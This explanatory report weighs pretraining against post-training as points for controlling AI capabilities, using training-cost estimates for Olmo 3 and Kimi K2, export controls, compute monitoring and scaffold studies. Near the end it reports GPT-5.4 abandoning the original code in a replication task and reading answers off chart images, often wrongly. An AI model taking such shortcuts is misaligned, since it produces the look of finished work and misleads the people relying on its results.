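# Pretraining or post-training: which is the better point for controlling AI capabilities?

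## How does a model get its capabilities, and what makes a stage a chokepoint?

Controlling AI capabilities means trying to decide who can use the most powerful AI systems and for what purposes. Governments and developers care about this because some abilities, such as designing pathogens or breaking into computer networks, could cause widespread harm if misused. A frontier model (one at least as advanced as the best of its day) gets its abilities in stages. Its developer first trains it on an enormous amount of text (pretraining), then trains it further (post-training), adds software and tools around it, and runs it for users. Controls can act at any of these stages. Limits on chip exports mostly affect training, security measures around the finished model protect what training produced, and rules for cloud companies apply to the computers on which people run it.

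Early rules on advanced AI focused on pretraining. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining used 90 to 99% of the computing power needed to train a model, according to an essay by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, and writers from Google DeepMind. Total training computation was therefore a reasonable proxy for a model's capabilities. Since then, post-training has used a growing share of that computing power and produced much of the improvement in capabilities, which reopens the question of where control works best.

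### One model from start to finish

Companies seldom publish what each stage of a model's training cost them. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, did so for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage, and the institute released the data, the code and the intermediate versions. The larger model has 32 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and suitable hardware can run the model and alter it.

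In pretraining the model learns to predict text. It assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the training software then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. Olmo 3 was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and program code. Researchers measure the computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The usual rule of thumb, six operations per weight per token, gives about 10²⁴ FLOP for this run. Two shorter phases followed: "midtraining" on text rich in mathematics, code and question answering, and an extension that lets the model handle long documents. The team included instructions and worked reasoning in the midtraining data to prepare the model for post-training, so the border between midtraining and post-training is partly a matter of convention.

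Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In this case the examples included written-out reasoning, which the model learned to imitate. Preference tuning came next, using pairs of better and worse answers. The last step was reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several complete attempts at a task, a scoring system grades each one, and the weights shift to make the moves in high-scoring attempts more likely. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of the method, supervised fine-tuning maximises the likelihood of the demonstrated tokens, while reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward of the model's own tokens. Reinforcement learning can therefore lead the model to a strategy that no demonstration contained.

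| Stage of Olmo 3 (32 billion weights) | Nvidia H100 chips | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 512, then 1,024 | 9.5 days, then 35 days |
| Midtraining | two runs on 512 each | 1.5 days |
| Long-document extension | 1,024 | 1 day |
| Supervised fine-tuning | four trial runs on 256 each | 2 days, with evaluation |
| Preference tuning | 64 per trial run | 18 hours per set of trials; several days in practice |
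| Reinforcement learning | 224 in the extended run | 5 days, then 21 more |

The work up to the first release took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 chips, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. A later 21 days of reinforcement learning would add roughly $226,000 at the same price. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the base model scored 43.8 and the final reasoning model 96.2, though under different test conditions. These costs cover only running a recipe that the team had already worked out on models of 7 billion weights or fewer. They also exclude the labour of the paper's more than sixty authors.

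Each training stage produces a new version of the weights. At two bytes per weight, the Olmo 3 file is about 64 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a pocket drive. Training also produces a recipe, consisting of the data mixture, the code, the settings and the know-how of the people who found them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, notes that this knowledge is held in documents, conversations and memories as well as in code. The Allen Institute gives away its weights and recipe, while commercial developers usually guard at least the recipe, and often both.

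A trained model on its own only produces text or other output. A scaffold, also called a harness, is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a way of working through long tasks. For example, Google DeepMind's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite it as a gain that came from the system around the model. Building a scaffold takes skilled engineers and some computing power for testing, and the product is ordinary software. They note that it spreads freely once its design is known.

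Serving the model to users takes inference compute, the computing power used to run a model rather than train it. A single copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), while a popular service needs thousands. The provider is left with usage records, and the user with the model's outputs. The outputs matter for control because other developers can train their own models on them, a practice called distillation.

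### Two meanings of post-training

People use "post-training" for two activities that differ greatly in cost. In the narrower, cheaper sense, it means elicitation, which is getting a model to show abilities it can already support by using prompting, fine-tuning, tools, a scaffold or more computing power when the model runs. Only fine-tuning is strictly training, since a prompt or a scaffold doesn't change the model's weights, but Goemans and colleagues, among others, count scaffolds as "post-training enhancements". In the broader sense, post-training includes reinforcement learning at a cost comparable to pretraining, which may give the model new abilities.

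Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues that most post-training is elicitation. It compares a base model to the chassis and engine a Formula 1 team starts the year with, before finding most of its speed through aerodynamics and adjustments. As an example, it cites OLMoE Instruct, an earlier open model whose average test score rose from 35 to 48 between two versions that shared most of their pretraining. The evidence for the opposing view, that post-training teaches specific skills, includes fine-tuning sets of up to 14.3 million mathematics examples. The article responds that most of the gain from such sets arrives early, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems goes further.

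Testing these views requires a definition of a new ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it solves at least once in unlimited attempts, each with a fixed number of rounds of interaction. Reinforcement learning *expands capability* if the trained model solves some problem outside the base model's boundary. It *improves efficiency* if the trained model is more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt than a base model that can also solve it. This definition is hard to apply because a language model normally gives every string of text some tiny probability, so almost any written answer would turn up in unlimited attempts. In practice, researchers compare models at a finite number of attempts, and the result depends on that number.

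At small scale the evidence favours elicitation. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) isolated 29 school mathematics problems that a model of 1.5 billion weights got wrong before reinforcement learning and right after it. Before reinforcement learning, the model could already solve all 29 when given 64 tries at each. *What Broke & Why* reports a similar pattern: first-attempt accuracy rose by about two points, while the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. But when the first study restarted a run that seemed to have levelled off and continued it for 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The paper attributes part of this rise to modest but real gains in reasoning.

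Agents that act over many steps provide stronger evidence that training can expand a model's capabilities. In *KARL* (2026), which trained knowledge agents from an openly available model, the trained version did better in two attempts than the base model did in sixteen. Sixteen attempts are too few to prove that the base model could never reach those answers, but the result is evidence against the idea that training only sharpens existing capabilities. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) attributes such cases to the search, interaction or new information that accompanies the reward, rather than to reinforcement learning itself.

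*Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that the general question of what post-training can do is badly posed, because the answer depends on the base model's starting point for the task. In its experiments, reinforcement learning helped only the versions of a model that already found a correct solution occasionally. Versions that never did first needed training in how to combine simpler skills, and then reinforcement learning brought large gains.

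Even a gain in reliability alone can change what a user can do. The small model above solved its 29 problems in 23.5% of single attempts. At that success rate per step, a task with ten independent steps, none of which the user can check, would succeed about once in two million tries. At 95% per step, it would succeed six times in ten. Repeated sampling can replace training only where the user can recognise a right answer and tolerate the failures.

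### Five tests of a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a step that everyone seeking a capability must pass through and that few parties can control. Whether a stage qualifies depends on how much it costs the actor, whether people can be kept from using it, how likely leaks are, how visible it is to an overseer, and whether there is another route to the same capability.

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models actors who weigh a capability's value against the cost of acquiring it, so each fall in cost brings in actors who previously found it not worth acquiring. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A control that raises the cost therefore delays these actors, and the length of the delay depends on how fast the underlying cost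 is falling.

Excludability is how far the holder of something can keep others from using it. A chip's owner can disconnect an unwelcome user, and capacity that one person is using is unavailable to anyone else. Published knowledge can't be withdrawn this way, and many people can use it at once. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. It rates the excludability of computing power as high, data and trained models as medium, and algorithms as low. These ratings apply to inputs and outputs rather than stages, so a stage can depend on an input that is easy to restrict, such as computing power, and still produce something harder to restrict, such as a trained model.

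Even if a developer can in principle keep others from using something, it may still leak. Model weights are a single large file that a developer can keep on a few secured servers. A training recipe is harder to protect because someone can overhear it or glimpse it on a screen, and employees who change jobs take part of it with them.

Visibility is whether an overseer can tell that the activity is taking place. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, which is hard to hide, but a few dozen chips running one copy of a model look like any other computing. Even an inspector who has located a data centre cannot tell which models run inside it unless the operator keeps records and reports them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) therefore proposes that cloud companies record and verify what their customers do, and enforce the rules when customers break them.

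The remaining test is what an actor can do when the stage is closed to them. Someone who cannot pretrain a large model may start from a free one, or let a smaller model make many attempts. Goemans and colleagues describe an open model with 4 billion weights that matched larger reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, by combining its own attempts in a new way. Such results hold for particular tasks, so the test has to be applied to each dangerous capability separately.

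### Why high cost alone does not make a chokepoint

The expense of training limits who can make a model, but an adversary only needs to obtain one, so the most expensive stage isn't necessarily the best place for control. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights would benefit from the chips, data and research that went into the model without paying for them. The thief would still need the model's architecture, which may be inferable from the weights, and computing power, which the report put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

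A high training cost therefore limits who has a model only while every copy is secure. Pretraining took most of Olmo 3's $2.75 million budget, but anyone can download the model. RAND sees no further value in securing particular copies of a model once its developer has published it. Developers have a better chance of protecting a model they keep private. Frontier weights can run to terabytes, which makes a bulk transfer easier to notice, and most staff can work with a model through an interface that doesn't let them copy it. RAND considers weights easier to protect than the architecture or the training data.

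### A small group, a company and a state

The results of the tests depend on the actor. A small group has a handful of people, rented or consumer chips, public software and open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. It could not pay for a frontier training run, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting are cheap enough for small teams, or even individuals, to make these models more capable. A well-funded company can hire specialists and rent or buy thousands of chips, but a government has some hold over it because it depends on suppliers, banks and courts.

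A state can also use its intelligence services, its power over its own companies, and assets that no developer can test against, such as classified weapons data or undisclosed software flaws. RAND divides attackers more finely, into five classes of increasing capacity, each with a matching security level.

Stolen weights and stolen recipes are also worth different amounts to different actors. Weights give an immediate capability to anyone with the hardware to run them. A recipe can improve successive models, but only for an actor with the chips, data and engineers to use it. A small group that obtained a recipe could still sell it to a company or a state.

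## What does pretraining cost, and whom does the cost keep out?

The most expensive training runs with public estimates cost several hundred million dollars each. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts xAI's Grok 4 at around $500 million and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 slightly lower. Both totals are rough estimates that include post-training. In a worked example, the article uses a figure of $200 million for GPT-4.5's pretraining.

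Estimates of how fast the cost is growing also differ. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found growth of 2.4 times a year since 2016 for the models that used the most computation. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, gives 3.5 times a year. Recent growth has been slower. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, finds that the cost of the most expensive known run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023. That is about a doubling each year, whereas growth of 3.5 times a year would have multiplied the cost by more than forty. The slower growth may partly reflect a period when developers concentrated on post-training smaller models. The data may also be incomplete, since Epoch AI acknowledges in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that it has limited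 data on closed frontier models after early 2025.

AI companies' compute budgets are much larger than the cost of any known training run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's president testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes its figure from the company's filing for its stock-market listing. This money pays for research and serving users as well as training, so these sums are closer to what a newcomer would need to compete with the leaders year after year than to the price of a single model.

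### The cost of one run, worked out

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI article, convert computation into money with one formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. It is below one because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The expression in brackets is the useful work one chip does in an hour, so dividing by it gives the number of chip-hours.

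The Chinese company Moonshot AI published enough about Kimi K2, an open-weight model from July 2025, for anyone to apply the formula. According to its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), the model has 1.04 trillion weights. It is a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only a few of its many specialised blocks, so just 32.6 billion weights are active for any one token. Only the active weights count towards the computation. Pretraining used 15.5 trillion tokens, and the usual six operations per weight per token give:

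6 × (32.6 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Moonshot trained the model on Nvidia H800 chips, which have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 25% utilisation, the run takes about 3.4 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour it costs $6.8 million, and a cluster of 4,000 chips would finish it in about five weeks.

The number of weights, the number of tokens and the type of chip come from Moonshot, but the utilisation and the price are assumptions. Denain and Wu use ranges of 15 to 35% for utilisation and $1.50 to $3.00 for a chip-hour, which put the cost of K2's run between $3.6 million and $17 million. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that chip-hours had become about 30% more expensive that year, which would raise the $6.8 million estimate to nearly $9 million.

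Pretraining K2, a competitive model in mid-2025, cost about as much as a large house in an expensive city. That excludes post-training, after which K2 scored 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 54.6% and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus scored 72.5%. None of the three used extended reasoning.

Moonshot's 2026 model, Kimi K3, is bigger, using 104 billion weights per token according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. If K3 were trained on the same chips as K2, at the same prices and on the same amount of text, the formula would give a cost of about $22 million. More text would raise the cost in proportion.

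### What the final run leaves out

A developer runs many experiments before its final training run. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on R&D compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared those totals with the estimated cost of the models each company released, and added an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

| Company | R&D compute spending over a year | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
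|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

"Final runs" here include post-training. The shares are uncertain, and MiniMax's depends heavily on one family of video models. Without that family, its share falls to 12.2% (90% interval 6.4 to 23.5%). If Moonshot's spending followed the same pattern as that of these three companies, a final run of $6.8 million would imply $30 million to $71 million of R&D compute. That excludes salaries, and Cottier and colleagues found that staff and chips were the largest expenses for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini.

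The rest of the compute money pays for trial runs at various scales, generating training data, and models that are never released. The K2 report describes some of these trials. When Moonshot's team trained a mid-sized model with a new method of adjusting weights, some internal values grew past 1,000, a warning that training might become unstable. The team devised a correction, and the full run had no spikes in its error. In other trials, splitting the model into more experts cut the computation needed for a given error by a factor of 1.69 compared with a much coarser split. Doubling the number of "attention heads", the components that relate tokens to one another, reduced the error by only 0.5 to 1.2% and raised the computation for handling long texts by 83%, so the team kept the smaller number.

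Anyone who reads the report gets these results without running the experiments. Denain and Wu list other ways a follower can reduce exploration: hearing rumours, training on a leading model's outputs, studying how that model behaves, or knowing that something is possible. Moonshot avoided part of the search by taking K2's general architecture from DeepSeek-V3, an earlier open model, but still ran its own trials before changing the number of experts and attention heads.

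If followers can skip most experiments, final runs should make up a larger share of their spending. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai does not, but Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. The data do support the weaker conclusion that a leader pays roughly ten times the cost of its final runs and a follower can pay less, though nobody has measured well how much less.

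### Large runs are visible, but small ones are not

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites the electricity that training consumes as one reason governments focus on computing power. A run's visibility depends on its size. At $2 per chip-hour, Grok 4's $500 million would buy 250 million chip-hours, or roughly 100,000 chips for 100 days. At the power draw of a typical H100 cluster, those chips would use about 125 megawatts.

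Outsiders can find a site of that size. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that draws 170 megawatts for its computers and cost an estimated $6.4 billion. Epoch AI estimated its capacity partly from satellite images and a model of its cooling equipment. By contrast, K2's run on 4,000 chips would draw about 5 megawatts. It would use 0.02% of the AI computing power that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, which was equivalent to roughly 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. K2's total training compute is also below the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

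Power use alone does not show what the computers are doing, because climate simulations and financial models also run for long periods at high power. Ansari notes that no published study has measured how often power-based detection would raise false alarms. Cloud companies can also monitor network traffic and chip activity. Software that examines all three has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but only where the operator cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

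### How far export controls restrict access to chips

Few companies can make advanced AI chips or the machinery for producing them. Since October 2022, the United States has used this concentration to restrict exports to China of the fastest chips and of chipmaking equipment, including lithography systems from the Dutch company ASML. Ansari points out that the controls provide no way to check who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries, or stop a buyer from combining many weaker chips. The Chinese company Moonshot trained K2 on Nvidia chips almost three years after the first controls.

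China's own production of AI chips is far behind. A leading AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two ratios puts Huawei's output of computing power at roughly 1/200 of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1/100 in 2028. But according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

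This kind of shortage limits the number and size of training runs more than it prevents any single run. The Horinger site has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. If its Huawei chips reached the utilisation assumed for K2, the site could repeat K2's pretraining in 42 hours. A run of 250 million chip-hours, the size of Grok 4's, would take a little over four months. But frontier training compute has been growing fivefold a year, and a run five times larger than Grok 4's would occupy the whole site for 21 months. Epoch AI considers runs longer than about nine months uneconomic.

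The assumption about utilisation favours Huawei. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. Developers can still train on Chinese chips at extra cost. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. The number of chips is not the obstacle, because even at a third of the H800's effective speed, 50,000 of them would finish a run of K2's size in nine days.

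### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Training keeps becoming more efficient. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that Moonshot credits K3's new architecture, data and methods with making training about 2.5 times as efficient as its previous model's. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the techniques behind reasoning models had cut the pretraining needed for a given performance roughly tenfold, but cautioned that the estimate rested on limited data and varied between benchmarks. Chip performance per dollar has also risen 49% a year since 2023.

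A rough projection can combine the hardware trend with the historical trend in algorithms, which halved the required computation every eight months. Together they cut the cost of a fixed level of performance by a factor of about 4.2 a year, or tenfold every 19 months. At that rate, a model as capable as Grok 4 would cost $50 million to train in early 2027 and $5 million in the second half of 2028. Another jump like the one from reasoning techniques would make those dates earlier, while higher rental prices, such as those of 2026, would make them later.

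The price of using AI has fallen faster still. Roodman (2026) finds in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks has dropped by a factor of 13 a year since 2023. This figure appears to measure the cost of running models, so it is weak evidence of how soon a newcomer could afford to train one.

Frontier training runs keep getting more expensive, while older capabilities keep getting cheaper to train. A government that wants to stay ahead of a rival cares about the cost of the newest models. A government worried about a particular ability, such as help with designing a pathogen, cares about the cost of the cheapest model that has it. A high training cost delays the spread of such an ability by a few years at most.

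### Training across many sites

Developers can also divide a run among several data centres. The largest developers have a reason to do so, because frontier training runs have been getting longer and will reach Epoch AI's nine-month limit on run length around 2027. After that, further growth in training compute requires using more chips at once, in either larger clusters or more clusters.

China opened a research network in December 2025 that links computers in 40 cities. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, an article by the data-centre contractor Introl, reports that the network's operators claim 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. If the claim holds for frontier training, a state loses very little efficiency by spreading training across distant sites. The claim is weaker evidence about anyone else, because the network relies on more than 34,000 miles of optical fibre that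 a small group could not build or rent.

Splitting a run makes each site harder to notice. If the 100,000 chips in the Grok 4 example were divided among 40 sites, each site would have 2,500 chips and use about 3 megawatts, which is ordinary for a data centre. Ansari adds that software that detects AI training becomes less accurate when a customer spreads the work over several cloud providers. But the total number of chips stays the same, so distributed training undermines satellite and power monitoring much more than it undermines export controls.

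### Who is shut out, and for how long

A small group cannot afford K2's pretraining today. If costs keep falling by a factor of 4.2 a year, the price will drop from $6.8 million in mid-2025 to about $70,000 in the second half of 2028, a delay of around three years for such a group. There is no sign of when it could afford to pretrain the newest models, since their cost is rising. But the group doesn't need to repeat K2's training, because Moonshot released the weights in July 2025, including those of the base model before post-training. Since then, the cost of pretraining has not kept anyone from getting capabilities at K2's level.

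A well-funded company can afford tens of millions of dollars, and Moonshot, which is not one of the leading American laboratories, has come close to the frontier. Its K3 model scored 57.1 on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 59.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 58.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that K3 came second to Claude Fable 5 on a test of office work done by AI agents. A company can also skip pretraining and start from the weights of one of Moonshot's Kimi models. The American firm behind the coding tool Cursor did this for its Composer model.

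For companies, losing a supplier of computing power is a greater risk than the price. Even Anthropic rents most of its computing power, and in 2026 it agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for one of xAI's data centres and part of another. A government that can give orders to the owners of such data centres can cut off a well-funded company's access to computing power.

States can afford pretraining, but they may have to wait for hardware. A one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and takes about two years to build, even for a buyer with access to chips. Without imports, China could still do individual training runs at the scale of the 2025 frontier, but it appears unable to match the largest American programmes until after 2028. A country without its own advanced chip industry depends on exporters, and stays excluded for as long as they restrict sales.

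## How much capability can be added cheaply after pretraining?

A group that downloads Kimi K2 can spend its money on improving the model instead of training one. These improvements also matter to the developer, because safety tests measure a model only with the tools and prompts that the testers used. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to estimate how much such improvements add. It reviewed published results for tools, prompting, scaffolds, methods of choosing among several candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. All of these are post-training in the narrow sense of cheap improvements to a trained model, which excludes the reasoning training behind recent models.

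### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers test different enhancements on different benchmarks, and ten points on a mathematics test aren't comparable with ten points on a test of general knowledge. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert each improvement into the extra training compute that would have produced it. The calculation has four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C, as efficiently as possible, and measure its performance without the enhancement.
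2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute C, this time with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to match the result of step 2.
4. Divide the two. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

A gain of 5 means that, on the benchmark, the enhanced model performs as well as one trained with five times as much compute. Usually nobody has trained the exact model that step 3 requires, so Davidson and colleagues look for a larger published model that the enhanced one beats. The gain is then at least the larger model's training compute divided by the enhanced model's.

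Their clearest example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights. Its makers started from an existing model, GPT-J, which took 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train. They fine-tuned it to call a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system. The fine-tuning ran for 2,000 steps, each on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Rounding the model to 6 billion weights, the usual rule of six operations per weight per token gives:

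6 × (6 × 10⁹) × (2,000 × 128 × 1,024) ≈ 10¹⁹ FLOP

Teaching Toolformer's base model to use tools took about 0.1% of the compute used to pretrain it. GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, roughly 20 times as much as Toolformer. Toolformer still beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

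Training a bigger model to reach the same level would have taken 20C of compute instead of C, an extra 19C. The fine-tuning took about 0.001C, so the extra training would have used about 19,000 times as much compute. With less rounding, the ratio is closer to 30,000.

The gain depended on whether the tools suited the task. On a set of question-answering tests, Toolformer beat a model trained with 7 times its compute, but it barely improved on translation, even though it had a translation tool. The calculator made up for a lot of training in arithmetic, though GPT-3 had no calculator in that comparison. It didn't make the small model as capable as GPT-3 in general.

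| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Running cost (multiple of original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools: Toolformer | above 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| Tools: WebGPT, which uses a web browser | about 13 on long-form questions | 0.01% | 1 |
| Prompting: a few solved examples | above 26 on one set of language tasks, about 2 on others | none | 5 to 50 |
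| Prompting: reasoning step by step | about 9 on several tests | none | up to 10 |
| Scaffold: LATS, which searches over possible actions | above 10 on programming | none | about 80 |
| Choosing solutions: a trained verifier picks one of 100 | above 26 on mathematics problems | 0.05% | 200 |
| Data: carefully cleaned scientific papers | above 67 on the hardest tests, about 5 on easier ones | 10% | 1 |
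| Data: coding puzzles that the model wrote itself | above 22 on programming puzzles | 0.04% | 1 |

How much the running cost matters depends on the user. A company that serves millions of customers can't easily pay 200 times as much for every answer, but someone who needs one good answer can.

A small share of training compute can still cost a lot. For a model whose pretraining cost $200 million, 0.1% is $200,000 and 10% is $20 million. For K2, at the earlier estimate of $6.8 million, the same shares are $6,800 and $680,000. The table also leaves out labour. Davidson and colleagues describe a mathematics verifier whose fine-tuning took about 0.001% of the training compute but required 800,000 human judgements of individual reasoning steps. At five seconds each, those would take more than 1,100 hours.

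### Limits of the 2023 estimates

Davidson and colleagues took their data from the papers that introduced each enhancement, whose writers had an incentive to choose benchmarks on which it did well. Some comparisons also mix different kinds of model. For example, Toolformer and GPT-3 differ in their training data as well as their size. The figure for step-by-step reasoning comes from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little text for its size. This made extra training compute look less useful than it was, and when Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models, they found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning.

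The ratio can also become meaningless. On a benchmark where more training hardly helps, even a modest improvement corresponds to an enormous amount of compute. For the model trained on cleaned scientific papers, one estimation method gave a gain of 1,700 on a mathematics test, and 1.2 million when the model's most common answer was also used as its final one. Davidson and colleagues called some of these values implausible. The table has only one scaffold because many agents raise a related difficulty. A language model on its own can't browse the web or run code, however long its developer trains it.

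The estimates also don't measure the effect of combining enhancements. Multiplying the gains for Toolformer, step-by-step reasoning and the verifier (20 × 9 × 26) would give 4,680, but Davidson and colleagues expect strongly diminishing returns. Results from the coding system AlphaCode support that expectation. Its developers added six techniques in turn to a model with 1 billion weights, and the share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. The score fell slightly after three of the six additions, and the gain from the whole set was about 6. Eli and Joel, working on risk assessment for the organisation SaferAI, later tried to estimate how such gains grow over time, but concluded that the data were insufficient. They said researchers needed to run experiments on combinations of enhancements and on benchmarks closer to dangerous abilities.

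The models in the table are also old. Step-by-step reasoning and web search were experimental in 2022 and are now standard features. More recent studies keep a current model fixed, change the setup around it, and report how much its score changes. They don't convert the result into training compute, which developers of closed models rarely disclose.

### One model in several scaffolds

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tracks how much scaffolds help on SWE-bench, the test of fixing real software bugs. It compares the strongest model in a minimal scaffold with the strongest model in the best scaffold that outside developers had built by the same date. The minimal scaffold, called ReAct, is a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and chooses its next action. The better scaffolds helped most in late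 2024, when they raised the average success rate by almost 40%. A new model in ReAct typically did not match the previous generation's best agent. The difference has since begun to shrink, but AISI can't tell whether scaffolds have become less useful, the benchmark has too few hard problems left, or scaffold builders need time to catch up with new models.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) examined the public results for 134 systems on 500 SWE-bench problems. Where one model appeared in at least two scaffolds, the median difference between its best and worst results was 15.6 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared in nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 problems, a difference of 29.8 points. Repeat entries of the same model in the same scaffold differed by a median of 5.4 points, so chance and small revisions explain only part of the spread. In a statistical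 fit to 20 pairings of model and scaffold, the estimated effects ranged over 37.6 points for scaffolds and 47.9 points for models. But the teams chose their own models and put in unequal effort, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the scaffold.

A controlled experiment can come closer. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. One scaffold was ReAct, another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a complete plan before acting. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% correctly with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. These figures exclude attempts spoiled by a fault in Anthropic's interface. If those count as failures, the difference between Opus's best and worst scaffolds falls to 14 points.

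ReAct also had somewhat different tools, so the way a scaffold organises the work may explain only part of the difference. This hardly matters to someone trying to get more out of a model, because tools and organisation are both cheap to change. The more elaborate scaffolds also made fewer tool calls, averaging 9 and 6 per attempt on the harder questions, compared with 22 for ReAct. In the 2023 estimates, by contrast, the LATS scaffold multiplied running costs by about 80.

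*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger difference on 39 tasks that require an agent to rerun the code behind published research. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 51.3% of them in an open-source scaffold called CORE-Agent and 94.9% in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task in CORE-Agent, so the scaffold wasn't simply bad. One possible explanation, based on the logs, is that GPT-5.4 read its answer from a picture of a chart in 56% of CORE-Agent runs, compared with 1% of Codex runs. It often did this after abandoning the original code, and answers read from charts were wrong about half the time.

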